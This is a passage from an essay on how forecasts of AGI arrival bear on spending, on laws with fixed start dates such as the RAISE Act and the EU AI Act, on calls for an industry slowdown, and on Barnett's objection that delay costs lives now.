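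Commenters replied that the expected date of AGI matters for large spending decisions. For a measure that works only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of arrival by then justifies spending twice as much. The date also matters for slow projects, because a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect loses more than half its importance if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. One safety researcher said he would scale up existing methods if he had five years, look for better ideas if he had ten, and spend more time training other people if he had 20.

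Brundage partly agreed. He had also made an exception for extreme cases, such as one year versus a hundred, and the forecasts of late 2026 come close to that. A government that expects superintelligence in 2027 might consider an emergency pause, but a pause would make little sense to a government that expects AGI in 2050.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a test for plans made when the possible dates range so widely. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the decisive events come later. Someone who spends their retirement savings on a campaign for a pause in 2027 fails the test because the savings will be gone if those events come later. A finance ministry with no plan for sudden mass unemployment fails it because the ministry will be unprepared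 if they come by 2027.

### Laws with fixed dates

Governments don't have one official forecast to plan around either. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent experts with the backing of some 30 countries, says AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. METR's findings have since made sharp acceleration more plausible.

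Legislators have nevertheless had to choose dates.

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports for models trained with very large amounts of computing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Risk controls and human oversight for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Similar duties for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers |
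| Illinois's AI audit requirement | 2028 | Audits of AI developers |

If AGI arrives around 2050, all of these laws will have been in force for more than 20 years, and legislators will have had plenty of time to correct them. If the Metaculus forecast of 2032 is right, regulators will have had four or five years of practice. But Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. On that forecast, Illinois's audits and the EU's second set of duties could easily begin after the arrival of the AI that makes them most necessary.

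The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, because companies and regulators weren't ready. Its lawmakers thereby assumed that waiting another 12 to 16 months would do little harm. This is reasonable if the software that screens job applicants in late 2027 works much like the software of 2026. On the fastest forecasts, however, the rules for fair hiring would start only weeks before AI could do most of the office jobs people were applying for. There would still be applicants to protect, because employers would take longer than that to adopt the AI, but the rules would already be out of date.

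New York's legislators also set a threshold, applying their law to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They assumed that dangerous capabilities will keep requiring that much computing, but more efficient methods could make a model below the threshold as capable as the ones the law was written for. They also assumed that a small failure will come before a large one, leaving officials time to respond to an incident report.

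Audits require a similar assumption about the speed of AI progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An audit as long as METR's, which took 11 weeks, might therefore describe a model the company had already replaced. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, an annual audit has to cover almost two years of change at the old rate.

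Legislators could avoid some of this by tying duties to events. A law might require an outside audit whenever a company's models pass a set level of capability, much as some economists want taxes and benefits to change automatically if unemployment rises. One possible measure is how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI published these figures for successive models in November and proposed that companies use such figures to pace their progress. But companies would produce the figures themselves, and those that wanted to avoid a duty would have a reason to improve their models in ways the measure missed.

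Brundage cites David Collingridge's dilemma that governments regulate a technology either too early, when they know too little about it, or too late, when it is hard to change. Collingridge recommended rules that are easy to reverse. These rules work well if advanced AI arrives late or disappoints, but they offer less protection if it arrives quickly, because a frightened or captured government can reverse them too.

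Leicht would put off most of the detailed rules for superintelligence. He thinks nobody yet knows enough to write them, and the proposals so far have mostly missed the point. He recommends preparing for the years between AGI and superintelligence, when voters will suddenly care about AI and governments may rush into drastic measures. That means working with unions and parties on job losses, giving poorer countries access to advanced AI so they don't feel threatened, and recruiting officials who understand the technology.

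Leicht assumes there will be such years, and says his argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. Lifland and his colleagues think there may be only months. If they are right, most of Leicht's programme would come too late. But a plan for job losses and officials who understand AI would be useful under almost every other forecast in the table, and neither costs much compared with what governments already spend.

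### "An extra year or two"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and asked for "an extra year or two". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, working inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

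A company that supports a slowdown without slowing down itself isn't necessarily hypocritical, since slowing down alone may only give its lead to a less careful company. But its support alone doesn't slow AI development. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that the details would help competitors go faster. If he is right, the redactions help keep competitors from speeding up, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone is keeping to a slower pace.

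The effect of delaying advanced AI by a year or two depends on when it would otherwise arrive. If a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, a two-year delay would allow every law in the table to take effect first. Resources for safety work would also be 21–56% larger, at the growth rates Forethought uses. If the date is 2050, a delay to 2052 would hardly matter, and there would be little reason to start slowing down now.

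A slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to judge. Lifland and his co-authors predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development, and they published the forecast to argue for a pause. If governments took that advice and no such AI appeared in 2027, people would probably remember the forecast as a false alarm.

### Barnett's objection

Delaying advanced AI would also harm people alive now if the technology would cure diseases and make them much richer. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, objects that the distant effects of today's choices are too unpredictable to outweigh these benefits. The same objection applies to Forethought's calculation, in which nearly all the value lies in the far future.

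Taylor and MacAskill's doubts about their own numbers give Barnett some support. If they could reverse their ranking of 2027 and 2035 by repeating the exercise on another day, the ranking is a weak reason to let anyone go without a medicine. MacAskill answers that some effects may last, because advanced AI could let whoever holds power keep it. This answer works only when someone can tell whether a policy will help or harm. That is fairly clear for a rule against secret loyalties in military AI, but much less clear for a general delay, which might help a democracy prepare or help a dictatorship catch up.

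The case for delay can also be made by counting only people alive today. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 21 million more deaths. But an AI catastrophe could kill all 8.2 billion people alive, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by just over a quarter of a percentage point. In the survey that Portfolio reports, the median researcher put the risk of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10%.

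Barnett can reply that a year's delay might not reduce the risk even by that much, or might increase it by giving reckless developers time to catch up. He could also say that the example is unfair to older people, who have the most to lose from waiting. Those are serious points, but they concern how a delay would affect people alive today, and researchers can at least look for evidence on that.

If, as he argues, distant effects are too uncertain to count, then only a policy's effects on people alive now matter, whether or not the policy concerns AI. A child benefit or a hospital budget then keeps nearly all of its importance. His objection weakens the case for dropping such questions to work on AI's effect on future generations, but not the case for AI safety as protection for people alive now.
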